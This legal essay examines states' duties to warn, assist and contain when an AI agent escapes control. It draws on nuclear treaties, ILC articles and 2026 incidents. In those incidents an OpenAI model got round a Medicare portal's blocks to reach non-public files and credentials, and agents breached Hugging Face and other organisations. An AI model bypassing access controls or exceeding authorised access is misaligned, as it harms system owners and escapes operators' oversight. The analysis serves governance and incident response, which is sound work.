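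A country under attack may lack the people to deal with an unfamiliar AI agent, while the developer's country has plenty. The closest model for such help is the 1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident or Radiological Emergency, the companion to the nuclear warning treaty. Under the convention, a state can ask for help directly or through the IAEA, no matter where the accident began, and should say what kind of help it needs. A state that receives the request must promptly decide whether it can assist and on what terms, but it may refuse.

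The state that receives the help directs and supervises it on its own territory. The treaty also deals in advance with questions that could cause days of delay in a crisis, such as who pays and whether foreign staff are immune from legal proceedings. Governments could settle similar questions for AI beforehand, such as who is liable if an engineer deletes a copy of an agent from a foreign hospital's server and accidentally deletes patient records with it.

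The International Law Commission's 2016 articles on protecting people in disasters apply more broadly, to calamitous events, natural or human-made, that seriously disrupt society through widespread loss of life, great suffering, mass displacement, or large-scale material or environmental damage. An AI agent that shut down a country's hospitals for a week could cause such a disaster, but one that broke into a single company's network would not.

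Under these articles, states must cooperate with one another in a disaster. The state where it happens has the primary role in directing relief, and must seek outside help if the disaster manifestly exceeds its own capacity. Other states need its consent to help there, but it must not withhold consent arbitrarily. Whenever possible, it should also give a timely answer to an offer made in good faith.

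The articles are not yet a treaty, though in December 2024 the General Assembly decided that states should conclude a binding agreement by the end of 2027. The rule against arbitrary refusal is probably the most contentious part. A government might have good reason to turn down engineers from a rival power, since they could learn a lot about its electricity grid while removing an AI agent from it. Refusing a list of the passwords the agent has stolen would be harder to justify, because the government could use the list without letting anyone in.

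### Containing an AI agent together

A state may not enforce its laws on another state's territory without permission, so the measures against an AI agent divide as follows.

| Measure | What a state can do alone | When it needs another state's consent |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing identifying traces | Send them to other governments | Not for traces it collected itself |
| Preserving logs | Order firms on its territory to keep them | To compel a firm abroad to keep them |
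| Cutting off accounts and computing power | Order firms on its territory to suspend them | To compel a foreign provider; disputed when a domestic provider's machines are abroad |
| Informing hosting firms | Warn them, including firms abroad | Not for a warning, but for any compulsory order |
| Deleting copies on machines abroad | Ask the host state or the owner to do it | On most governments' view, before doing it remotely |
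| Sending engineers | Offer them | Always |

Identifying traces are details that let other people recognise the agent. They might include the internet addresses it uses, the accounts it has taken over, and the fingerprints of its files. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents. A data centre can use it to search for exact copies without receiving the file. But changing even one character in the file produces a different code, so investigators would also need to share descriptions of how the agent behaves. Governments may have reasons to keep some of this secret, but they can often send the traces without explaining how they got them.

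Logs may not last long, so states need a fast way to request those held abroad. The Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 Council of Europe treaty, lets one member ask another to preserve computer data quickly, for at least sixty days, while it prepares a formal request for the data. Members also run round-the-clock contact points. But the treaty serves criminal investigations, and if nobody meant the agent to break in, it is doubtful that anyone committed a crime. Investigators may not know at the start whether a person directed the agent, so they could reasonably open a criminal inquiry. If it became clear that the escape was an accident, their use of the treaty could be challenged.

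Cutting off accounts may be the fastest way to stop copies that run on rented machines. Suppose the agent has rented servers in four countries from a provider in the state of origin. The provider can probably suspend the account under its own contract, without anyone entering a foreign data centre. It is disputed whether a government that orders the suspension is exercising power only at home or also in those four countries. Telling the four governments at the same time would reduce the chance of a quarrel. The provider should also check whose account it is, because suspending one that the agent is using with a hospital's stolen credentials might shut down the hospital's own systems.

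Hosting firms can often act before their governments have found the right official. It is therefore sensible for a state to call a data centre abroad directly, but the state should also call the host government, because only that government can compel the firm to act if it refuses.

Deleting a copy from another country is the most legally doubtful measure. Most governments that have taken a position consider at least some such intrusions violations of sovereignty, although the United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule in cyberspace. Police did something similar in January 2021, when authorities from eight countries took over the servers behind Emotet, a program that criminals used to infect computers around the world. They replaced its next update with a file that removed Emotet from infected machines that April. Those machines were in many more than eight countries,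 so the police probably did not have every government's consent. The operation shows that states may tolerate a helpful intrusion, but not that they consider it lawful.

The ruling against Britain's minesweeping suggests that other states have no general right to enter a host state's computers, even if its government refuses both to act and to consent. A state facing a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest could plead necessity, which the law of state responsibility accepts as a narrow excuse for breaking a rule. It would have to show that no lawful measure, such as blocking the agent at its own border routers, would have been enough.

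### Acting first and consulting at the same time

A state of origin could breach its duty to prevent harm if it waited for other states to agree on a plan before disconnecting an AI agent. The International Law Commission considers states obliged to act unilaterally to prevent significant cross-border harm. A state must also ensure that operators follow the conditions of their permits, and withdraw a permit where necessary. A government would struggle to meet that standard if it had no legal power to make a developer shut down its servers.

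The restriction in *Pulp Mills* does not prevent a state from disconnecting an agent while it is still contacting other states. Uruguay had to hold off building during talks because the building was the source of the risk, but disconnecting an agent reduces the risk. *Lake Lanoux* supports this, since the tribunal would not let a disagreement paralyse a state's power over its own territory.

But emergency measures can harm the countries they are meant to protect. Switching off an entire data centre might stop the agent but also take down a foreign ambulance service that rents space there. An abrupt shutdown could also erase the machines' working memory, which might hold the only record of where the copies went. Good faith then requires at least a quick call beforehand if there is time. If there is not, the state of origin should choose the measure that is easiest to undo. For example, it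 could cut the agent's network connection but leave the machine on, or freeze an account without deleting its contents.

A state that has acted alone must then consult the others about everything still open, such as when to restore the service, who examines the machine, and whether the developer may run the model again. The other states cannot reverse the first decision by objecting to it, but they can ask for the reasons and propose a better next step. A government that is still refusing their calls ten hours after it acted will struggle to show that it is consulting in good faith.

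## What may a state keep secret when it warns others?

When a state warns others about an escaped AI agent, Article 14 of the prevention articles allows it to withhold information that is vital to its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, or that concerns intellectual property. It must still cooperate in good faith with the state likely to be affected and provide as much information as the circumstances allow. It can therefore hardly use Article 14 to justify sending no warning.

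### What article 14 protects

The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) describes withholding information as a narrow exception. The information a state should still provide includes a general description of the risk and the type and extent of harm the other state may face. For an AI agent, a state might warn that the agent is entering hospital networks with stolen passwords and could lock patient records. The state would not have to explain how the model works.

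The International Law Commission's wording is looser for commercial information than for security information. Security information must be "vital", but a state may withhold anything "concerning intellectual property", which could describe nearly every record an AI developer holds. National law also normally determines what counts as an industrial secret. The UN Watercourses Convention is stricter and exempts only information vital to national defence or security. The Commission included commercial grounds, noting that some hazardous activities would very probably use sophisticated technology involving information that national law protects. The main check on a government that withholds too much is the duty of good faith.

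Article 14 probably applies to emergency warnings, but this is not certain. The commentary calls it an exception to articles 8, 12 and 13, which cover notice before an activity is authorised, exchanges of information while it is under way, and information for the public. The commentary does not mention article 17, which requires states to provide "all relevant and available information" in an emergency, and an affected state could argue that the omission was deliberate. But the text of article 14 is not limited to particular articles, and few governments would agree to send military secrets to a rival, even in an emergency. Still, the omission is a reason to read the exception narrowly when lives are at risk.

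Article 14 also mentions only the state of origin. Under article 12, an affected state should pass on anything it knows that might help prevent harm. A hospital's logs might show where an agent went next, but they might also show where the hospital's defences are weak. The text gives the hospital's government no express right to withhold the logs.

### Confidentiality in the nuclear treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) protects secrets differently, by limiting what recipients may do with them. Under article 5(3), other states may use the detailed information they receive without restriction, unless the notifying state provided it in confidence. No clause in the treaty allows the notifying state to withhold information.

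The clause covers only the detailed second message. The first notice, which gives the nature, time and place of the accident, has no confidentiality protection. This makes sense, because a government can't move cattle indoors or tell people to stay at home without revealing that something has happened.

States could accept these terms partly because the Convention requires them to share little that is secret. Article 5 mostly lists facts about the release and where it is heading, which a neighbour can use without knowing how the reactor was built. An AI treaty could likewise list what defenders need, such as the accounts an agent has taken over, and leave out the model's design. It could also let a state mark details as confidential, but relying on that mark to protect a valuable secret from a rival would be risky.

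### How the International Court reviewed a refusal

The closest judicial guide is the International Court of Justice's *Questions of Mutual Assistance* (2008), a judgment on France's refusal to give Djibouti a criminal file. Bernard Borrel, a French judge, had died in Djibouti in 1995. In November 2004 a Djiboutian judge investigating his death asked for the French file, which ran to 35 volumes. A treaty between the two countries required them to help each other's criminal investigations, but let a state refuse if it "considers" that helping is likely to prejudice its security or other essential interests. The French investigating judge, Sophie Clément, refused because the file contained documents from the intelligence services.

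The court held that France had very considerable discretion but had to use it in good faith, for reasons that the treaty allowed. It accepted Clément's reasons. It noted that she had not explained why France could not send part of the file with passages blacked out, but did not hold this against France. *Declaration of Judge Keith*, by one of the court's members, observes that the court's treatment of her reasons showed how limited it understood its power of review to be.

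France lost on another point because the treaty required it to give reasons for any refusal, and its ambassador had written only that France was "not in a position to comply". France said that its justice ministry had sent an earlier letter citing the relevant clause, but could not prove it. The International Court of Justice added that citing the clause would not have been enough, since "some brief further explanation was called for". An explanation lets the refusing state show good faith and lets the other state see whether changing its request would avoid the problem. France was still in breach even though Djibouti eventually learned the reasons from France's court papers.

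In *Certain Questions of Mutual Assistance in Criminal Matters (Djibouti v. France)* (International Court of Justice, 2008), France faced mild consequences for failing to give reasons. It could still rely on the security exception, and according to the press release for the judgment, the finding of a violation was itself the remedy.

A court might review a refusal under article 14 more strictly. The article omits the word "considers", so the judges could ask whether the information really was vital. It also expressly requires as much information as possible, which would make it harder to excuse a government that never considered sending an edited version. Article 14 does not expressly require a government to give reasons, but one that gives none will struggle to show good faith. If a government explains that describing an agent's method of entry would expose its own defence network, the other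 state can ask for a list of accounts to block instead.

### Exposing what a model can do

A government may worry that a warning will reveal how capable its best AI model is. If its armed forces use the model, the security exception plausibly covers the model's design, its test results and abilities that the escaped agent has not used. The exception is harder to apply to what the agent is already doing abroad, because foreign engineers may be watching it.

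A limited warning could describe what the agent has done, which kinds of system are at risk and what has stopped it so far, without explaining how the agent acquired its skills. But the government must not understate the danger, for example by warning only about stolen email passwords when the developer knows that the agent could disable a power station.

The hardest case is a copy of the model on a rival's territory. If the state of origin says which server holds the copy, the rival may be able to seize a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. Article 14 seems to allow the state of origin to withhold the server's address at first. Meanwhile, it could ask the hosting firm to suspend the account and tell the rival how to block the copy's attacks. If neither step worked and the copy was about to shut down a hospital, continued secrecy would be very hard to defend as good faith.

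### Revealing a weakness that nobody has fixed

If an agent spreads through a flaw in a common program, criminals could learn from a detailed warning how to use the same flaw. Article 14 does not mention this danger. A government could call the details of the flaw vital to its national security if its own ministries run the program. Otherwise it would have to argue that publishing them would increase the harm the prevention articles are meant to prevent.

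Software engineers have long dealt with this problem through coordinated disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the program's maker, and the two try to agree on a publication date, often about three months away. The maker prepares a fix, sometimes with help from a national computer emergency team, and releases it with advice to users. The full technical details may be held back until most users have had time to install the fix. Finders often set a deadline because without one the maker may never fix the flaw.

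Publishing a software flaw early lets users protect themselves but also shows attackers where to look, while publishing late leaves users exposed to anyone who has already found it. Releasing a fix also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the new version of the program with the old one. Users who are slow to update may therefore be in more danger after the release than before it. If attackers are already using the flaw, those who discovered it commonly shorten the wait before publishing to days, because secrecy no longer protects the victims.

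An escaped agent that is using a flaw in a program calls for the same urgency. The state of origin could give the program's maker the full details immediately and, on the same day, advise other governments to disconnect the program from the internet or switch off remote access to it. This advice would identify the program without describing the flaw. It would help a clinic that can manage without the program for a day, but not one that needs it to run its intensive care unit.

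The state of origin must also choose who gets the details before the fix is ready. If it tells the emergency teams of fifty countries, one of them may pass the details to an intelligence service that wants to exploit the flaw, so it could start with the countries where the agent is active. Its own intelligence service may also have been using the flaw and want to keep it secret. That might be a reason to withhold the technical description, but not the advice to disconnect.

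### Protecting a national company

Article 14 protects a company's industrial secrets, so a government can leave the developer's source code and customer list out of a warning. It does not protect the company's reputation, sales or share price, and the AI system's escape is not an industrial secret in any ordinary sense. National law normally defines such secrets, so a government could pass a law that makes every incident report a trade secret, but a definition written to avoid giving warnings would be evidence of bad faith.

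The nuclear treaty requires a state to identify the facility or activity involved. The prevention articles do not list what a warning must include, so a state's first message about an AI agent could omit the developer's name if foreign engineers can recognise and block the agent without it. The state would have to give the name if those engineers needed to know which of the company's services to disconnect.

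### Appearing to admit responsibility

Article 14 has no exception for information that might help another state bring a claim. The International Law Commission left such claims open, so a warning neither admits fault nor protects a government from a claim. The facts in a warning could become evidence, especially the time officials learned of the escape.

A government can reasonably leave out of its warning any opinion on who was to blame. It could report that an AI system run by a company on its territory is entering foreign networks, give the suspected cause, and reserve its position on responsibility. Staying silent to avoid a claim would be riskier. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania's secrecy counted against it.

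### How silence makes an accident look like an attack

A state that finds a foreign AI agent in its electricity grid may conclude that another government sent it. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai have proposed ways to reduce this danger, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Jiang also warns that one country's defensive AI might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack and retaliate.

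He proposes a military hotline on which a government could describe an unusual AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The last description is particularly useful because officials can call before they know what happened. Before the United States and China agreed on an incident channel in September 2026, they discussed notices that could also cover AI actions the other side might mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

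The victim of an attack may have to wait for an explanation. According to Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*, Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-source AI models, reported a cyberattack days before OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. If the victim had been a power company in a rival state, that state's government would have had ample time to blame the wrong people and retaliate.

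### Whether a rival can believe the warning

A government that had ordered an attack might call it an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thought it unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

A government that says it lost control of an AI agent by accident is more credible if its warning helps the receiving state lock the agent out, because an attacker has less reason to give that help. Suppose, using invented figures, that the receiving state thinks an accident and an attack equally likely, and expects a government to claim an accident in 90 per cent of real accidents and 80 per cent of attacks. The claim alone raises the probability of an accident only from 50 to about 53 per cent. Suppose the government also sends a working list of the passwords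 the agent has stolen, which the receiving state would expect in 80 per cent of accidents and 10 per cent of attacks. The claim and the list together raise the probability to 90 per cent.

The details that make a warning believable may be the ones a government most wants to withhold. It can partly avoid this problem by sending facts the other state can check. If it announces that it will disconnect a data centre at 14.00 and the attacks from that address stop then, the recipient has some evidence that the warning is true without seeing the model. A suspicious government is less likely to accept a program for removing the agent, because it would have to install a rival's software on its power grid during an apparent attack. None of this rules out deception, since an attacker could shut down one agent to hide another. But the recipient can change the stolen passwords whether or not it believes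 the sender's explanation.

Past crises between the United States and China give little reason to expect quick trust. American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. Washington called it a mistake caused by faulty maps, but Beijing did not accept this. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, records that President Jiang Zemin refused to take President Clinton's call for several days. After a mid-air collision in 2001, China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer. The Straits Times also reports the doubts of Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who says that Chinese officials will not communicate until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A state of origin should put the most useful facts in its first message, because it may not get the chance to explain them later.

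Governments could build some trust before a crisis. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope, drawing on the two countries' existing talks about military safety at sea. Officials who had exchanged accurate notices about minor incidents would have some basis to judge a serious one. If the sides in a dispute have not agreed within six months on how to settle it, Article 19 of the prevention articles lets either side demand an impartial fact-finding commission. The commission would come far too late to prevent retaliation, but it could establish whether a warning was honest, which would affect how other states treat the next warning.

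## Have governments treated AI incidents as something they must warn each other about?

In 2026, AI agents entered other organisations' computers without permission several times, giving governments their first real occasions to warn each other about uncontrolled AI activity. A customary duty to warn would exist only if governments generally gave such warnings and did so because they believed the law required it. The most detailed record comes from Australia, where an American company's agent got into a government website in June and the government heard nothing until September.

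### The breach of the Medicare portal

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, has a website where anyone can look up Medicare statistics. In June OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked an experimental model to research public spending on medicines. Anthony Albanese said in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) that the site repeatedly blocked the model, but the model found a way round the blocks and reached files that were not public. OpenAI had not authorised this, so the breach counts as uncontrolled AI activity, even though the model was only trying to answer a question.

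On 23 November Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach to parliament. Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. The timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses Australian Eastern Standard Time. San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, was 17 hours behind, so some accounts date the breach to 18 June and others to 19 June.

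| Event | Canberra | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | About 4–5 a.m., 19 June | About 11 a.m. to noon, 18 June |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | By 12 August | By 12 August |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 2.42 a.m., 10 September | 9.42 a.m., 9 September |
| Staff find the email | 2.12 p.m., 11 September | 9.12 p.m., 10 September |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness | 15 September | 14 or 15 September |
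| The prime minister's office learns of the breach | About 19 September | About 19 September |
| Albanese announces it | 24 September | 23 September |

OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Australian officials then took nine days to tell the prime minister's office.

OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia uses to collect security tips from the public. The company wrote that it had found a "security vulnerability", described what the model had read and written, and offered a briefing. Staff found the email about 35 hours after it arrived, in a daily check of the inbox, and the next Monday they began to test whether the weakness was real. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed it, and the agency informed the cyber security centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence service. But according to Information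 Age, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute had to wait as long as the prime minister's office to be told.

A state generally knows what its agencies know, so Australia probably knew of the breach on 11 September, when Services Australia's staff read the email. If the agent had still been using the Medicare server to attack computers in New Zealand, Australia might have owed New Zealand a warning then, about a week before its prime minister heard of the breach.

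OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). By then, OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for about three weeks, though it is unclear whether Altman knew.

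### What the delay achieved

OpenAI attributed the delay between discovery and notification to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, gave a similar explanation to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he added that the company had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information".

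The extra weeks don't seem to have produced an accurate warning. In the September email, OpenAI's team wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) relays OpenAI's later account, which lists credentials among the things the model retrieved from Services Australia. An agency that relied on the email might have left those credentials unchanged. A short notice in August, followed by corrections, would have served Australia better than a long check that still produced a mistake. The nuclear treaty's two-stage notice works on the same principle.

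Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. This is a serious problem for the United Nations cyber norms, under which the victim usually complains first.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (28 September 2026). It identified activity involving four Australian bodies, and the facts differed a good deal between them.

- At Services Australia, the model ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote new ones.
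- At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, it used a public mapping tool and received some technical information about the system, but no individual crime records.
- At the Victorian health department, agents retrieved settings and aggregate survey statistics, and OpenAI could not tell how much of this should have been accessible.
- At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to bypass access controls failed, and the downloaded material appears to have been public.

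A strict rule about "breaches" might cover only the first of these. In the Victorian case, only the health authorities could say whether the agents had gone too far, because the answer depended on the authorities' own access policies. A developer that waits to establish a breach before reporting may therefore never report some incidents that matter. Failed attempts can also be worth reporting. On the morning of the Medicare breach, the same agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Institute of Health and Welfare.

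That failed attempt could not have prompted a warning to Services Australia, however, because OpenAI did not know what its agent was doing. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that developers have largely been unaware of these incidents as they happened. By August the agent had long since left the portal, and it is doubtful that the breach was still an emergency under article 17 of the prevention articles, which covers sudden danger. But a duty to warn that ended when the agent stopped would have left Australia without a warning it plainly needed, because the weakness in the website remained and somebody else could have exploited it.

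### Did the United States know, and did Australia complain?

Albanese complained to the company. He told reporters in New York that he had spoken to Altman and expressed Australia's "extreme concern", and he objected to both the delay and the use of a public mailbox. He set up a task force, referred the incident to a parliamentary committee, and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence that should go to the Australian Federal Police. Marles said the breach raised questions about whether Australian law had been broken.

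No known record shows that any American agency knew of the Medicare breach before Australia did, or that Australia complained to the United States government. The lack of records proves little, because allies often raise such matters in private and little has been made public so far.

If OpenAI knew but no American official did, the United States did not breach a duty to warn that depends on actual knowledge. Australia could argue that the United States should have known, but it would have to identify something that should have prompted officials to ask. California's reporting law would probably not have helped, since nobody was hurt.

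American agencies did learn about incidents on their own websites. According to CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites*, OpenAI's agents interacted over the summer with sites belonging to the Commerce Department, the Education Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. OpenAI told CNN that it had notified the agencies. If it did so before 10 September, Australia can argue that officials in Washington had some reason to ask whether the agents had also strayed onto foreign government sites. That argument is much weaker if the notices came later.

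Albanese did not know about the American cases when he announced the Medicare breach, according to FBC News' *Government's AI hack reveal all in the timing* (2026). Once they became public, he cited them as further proof that the world needed to rein in AI, and spoke of dozens of such incidents. The US government apparently had not told him about them beforehand, but that is far from showing that it withheld a warning it owed.

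The case is also a poor test of the duty because reading the portal's files probably did not cause "significant" harm. Marles said that the portal held only aggregated data, with no patient histories or bank details, according to Cyprus Mail (2026). Australia would have a stronger argument under the Corfu Channel principle, because entering a government's own server plausibly violates that state's rights, but that would again raise the question of what the United States knew.

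Australia also had reasons not to take its complaint to Washington. The Cyprus Mail notes that Australia's ban on social media for children had already drawn American criticism, and the government was trying to attract investment from AI companies. As after Chernobyl, the fact that a state made no claim is poor evidence that it thought it had no legal ground for one.

### Who told whom in the other incidents

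OpenAI found the Australian incidents because of the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it publicly on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out.

Both companies are American, so the attack does little to clarify what governments owe each other. It matters mainly because it prompted OpenAI to search its records of earlier training and testing. The search now reaches back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI says the search involves about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Other countries may therefore keep learning about old incidents for months.

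Metz and colleagues report that by 25 September OpenAI had notified "dozens" of organisations, including governments and universities. By the Sydney hearing on 6 October, the number had passed 100 worldwide. Altman wrote that the company was prioritising its work by severity. A company that does this privately also decides which foreign governments hear first, so a government with a minor breach might wait weeks for news it would have wanted immediately.

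Outsiders found some of the incidents. Researchers at Transluce, an AI research laboratory, said they had detected agents behaving in this way since at least March, including unsuccessful attempts on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and a University of New Mexico library. They also supplied the evidence for the New York Times report on the American government websites. A third country could easily have learned about these cases from a newspaper before any government or developer told it.

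OpenAI's competitors have disclosed incidents too. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in July that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic told the Sydney inquiry that it knew of no incidents involving Australian government websites. Google and Meta have reported that their agents accessed outside systems.

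The newest case shows that governments can struggle to tell what kind of incident they are facing. On 30 November Canada announced unauthorised activity on its federal networks that might have involved AI-enabled tools. The next day Prime Minister Mark Carney confirmed that some data had been compromised, according to Western Standard's *Carney confirms federal data compromised in suspected AI-enabled cyberattack*. Canada's information office added that organisations around the world had found similar incidents. Nobody has shown that an AI system was acting without its operator's permission. A criminal or a foreign government may simply have used AI as a tool, which would make the incident an ordinary cyberattack.

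The Canadian announcement is still useful as state practice because a government warned the public while its investigation was under way. Officials did not name a culprit or the departments affected, but they said they would contact the people whose data had been exposed. Carney said Canada was working with international partners. A government can evidently provide useful information before it finishes investigating, although this announcement concerned an attack on Canada, not a danger spreading from Canada to other states.

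In the Medicare and American cases, the company warned the body whose website its agents had used. In the Hugging Face and Canadian cases, the victim told the public. Proving a custom among states requires examples of governments warning other governments, and OpenAI's hundred notices are not such examples. Governments' responses to those notices do count as evidence, and so far the best-documented response is Australia's anger at receiving one so late.

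### The channel between the United States and China

The incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 is closer to the kind of practice that could support a duty, because governments would use it themselves. The two countries have unusually strong reasons to want such a channel, since both have nuclear weapons and each suspects the other of cyber espionage.

But a channel only gives officials a way to send a warning. It becomes part of a legal duty if the two governments also accept that they must use it. In a 1971 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each undertook to notify the other immediately of an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The treaty specifies what triggers the warning, how quickly it must be sent and who must receive it. Announcing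 an AI channel does not by itself settle any of these points.

Governments would have trouble deciding which incidents should trigger a warning. If the trigger were any unauthorised entry into the other side's government systems, the United States would have to report a breach as minor as the one in Australia, and officials might receive so many notices that they stopped reading them carefully. If the trigger were only incidents that could be mistaken for an attack, the Medicare breach would probably not qualify, but an identical breach of a Chinese military supplier's statistics page might. Whether an agent's conduct required a warning would then depend on how nervous the victim was likely to be.

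The two governments would also have to name contacts with enough authority to act. Australia's experience supports this, since its cyber security staff had read OpenAI's email about eight days before the prime minister's office heard of the breach. If an American warning about an agent in a Chinese power grid went to a junior official in Beijing with no authority to forward it, Chinese commanders could spend days assuming that the United States had attacked them.

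A deadline could run from when the developer learns of an incident or from when its government does. Suppose Washington promises to warn Beijing within an hour of learning that an American agent has entered Chinese systems. If OpenAI took 29 days to tell Washington, as it did with Services Australia, Washington could keep its promise and Beijing would still get the warning a month late. The channel would therefore be of limited use for accidents at private companies unless each government also required its developers to report quickly.

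Even a well-designed channel between the United States and China would not carry a warning to Australia. An American official who learned of the Medicare breach would have needed another route, perhaps an intelligence link or a call between computer emergency teams. The United States and Australia are close allies and have many such routes, but a smaller country with fewer connections might depend entirely on the developer's email.

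### Binding rules and political promises

On 21 September, Australia, Singapore and more than 20 other countries backed a call for control of frontier AI models. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway had initiated it on the sidelines of the UN General Assembly. FBC News describes the joint statement as a call for global AI standards and human control. The statement is a political commitment, so a government that signed it could be criticised for tolerating uncontrolled systems, but a general promise to cooperate on standards does not oblige it to warn another state when an agent escapes.

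President Donald Trump attacked calls to slow AI in his speech at the UN. Opposing limits on development is compatible with favouring incident warnings, and the American channel with China suggests that his administration saw some value in them. But his hostility makes a broad treaty less likely, and any warning system without the United States would leave out the home government of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

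OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council on 23 September that countries needed accurate and speedy reports so that the "world can learn from failures before they become catastrophes", according to CNN. On the same day, New York time, Albanese announced that OpenAI had taken too long to report a failure. Altman's statement weakens the objection that developers could not meet a duty to report, although it does not create that duty in law.

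The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, is the binding text that comes closest to requiring governments to share information about AI incidents. States that join must exchange, "as appropriate", relevant and useful information about AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law. States outside Europe can join too. The requirement would seem to cover an AI agent that shut down hospitals, because it would threaten patients' lives.

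The convention is still far from a treaty on emergency warnings. It sets no deadline for exchanging information, and the stipulation "as appropriate" gives each government considerable discretion. It does not cover national defence, and it generally excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. OpenAI was running an internal model it did not intend to release, so a government in the same position could argue that the convention did not apply. An affected state would reply that the exception is meant for cases such as testing a model on the open internet. That reply is persuasive if the test affects a hospital, but much less so if it affects a page of Medicare statistics.

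Two other arrangements are voluntary, and neither obliges one state to warn another. A code of conduct published in 2023 by the G7, a group of rich democracies, encourages AI developers to share information about incidents with governments and each other. In 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, proposed a common format for reporting AI incidents. A shared format would help a government that receives a warning from abroad find which systems are affected and what harm has occurred so far.

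The international network of AI safety institutes, which began work in 2024 with Australia and the United States among its members, might be a sensible place to send warnings. Its staff test advanced models, so they would be more likely than an ordinary help desk to understand a notice about an escaped agent. But the notice would have to reach them, and Australia's institute waited nine days to hear about a breach that another part of the same government already knew about. The network was set up for research and testing, so governments would have to change its mandate before it could handle warnings.

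At a meeting in Venice in 2024, Chinese and Western researchers in the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for emergency preparedness agreements between countries. National AI authorities would commit to incident reporting, contingency plans and agreed warning signs that a system was becoming dangerous. Such agreements would cover more than a notification treaty and take longer to negotiate. A treaty limited to warnings might be easier, since governments could agree to report an escaped agent without agreeing on when a model is too dangerous to build.

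Australia may act sooner through domestic law. It is considering mandatory reports of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome, and dedicated AI safety legislation is expected in 2027. OpenAI has also offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments disclose incidents. A mandatory reporting law would require foreign companies to warn Australia, so Australia could get much of the protection it wants without asking the United States to accept a duty to warn. But if many countries passed such laws, a developer might have to send dozens of reports in the first hours of an emergency, each on a different form, while its engineers were still trying to stop the agent.

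### Whether a custom is forming

Someone who sees an emerging duty can point out that nobody defended OpenAI's silence. Albanese called it unacceptable, Kwon apologised for it, and the company promised to notify victims immediately in future. Customary rules often begin with such complaints, and similar anger after Chernobyl soon led to a treaty. Other governments can now cite this example when an agent gets into their own systems. The United States and China, which agree on little else about AI, have accepted that they need a way to tell each other about accidents, and more than 20 countries have asked for international standards.

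Customary law may already require a state to warn others of serious danger from its territory. If it does, that duty would apply to these AI incidents too, and the lack of a practice specific to AI would matter less than it appears to.

Someone who sees no duty between states will point out that OpenAI warned Australia, and Australia complained to OpenAI. Albanese attributed the failure to a company and wanted offences under national law investigated. None of the officials quoted above claimed that the United States had been legally obliged to warn anybody. Ministers also use the word "unacceptable" for failures that break no law. Under the two-part test for custom, disapproval without any appeal to the law is weak evidence of *opinio juris*, however strongly a government expresses it.

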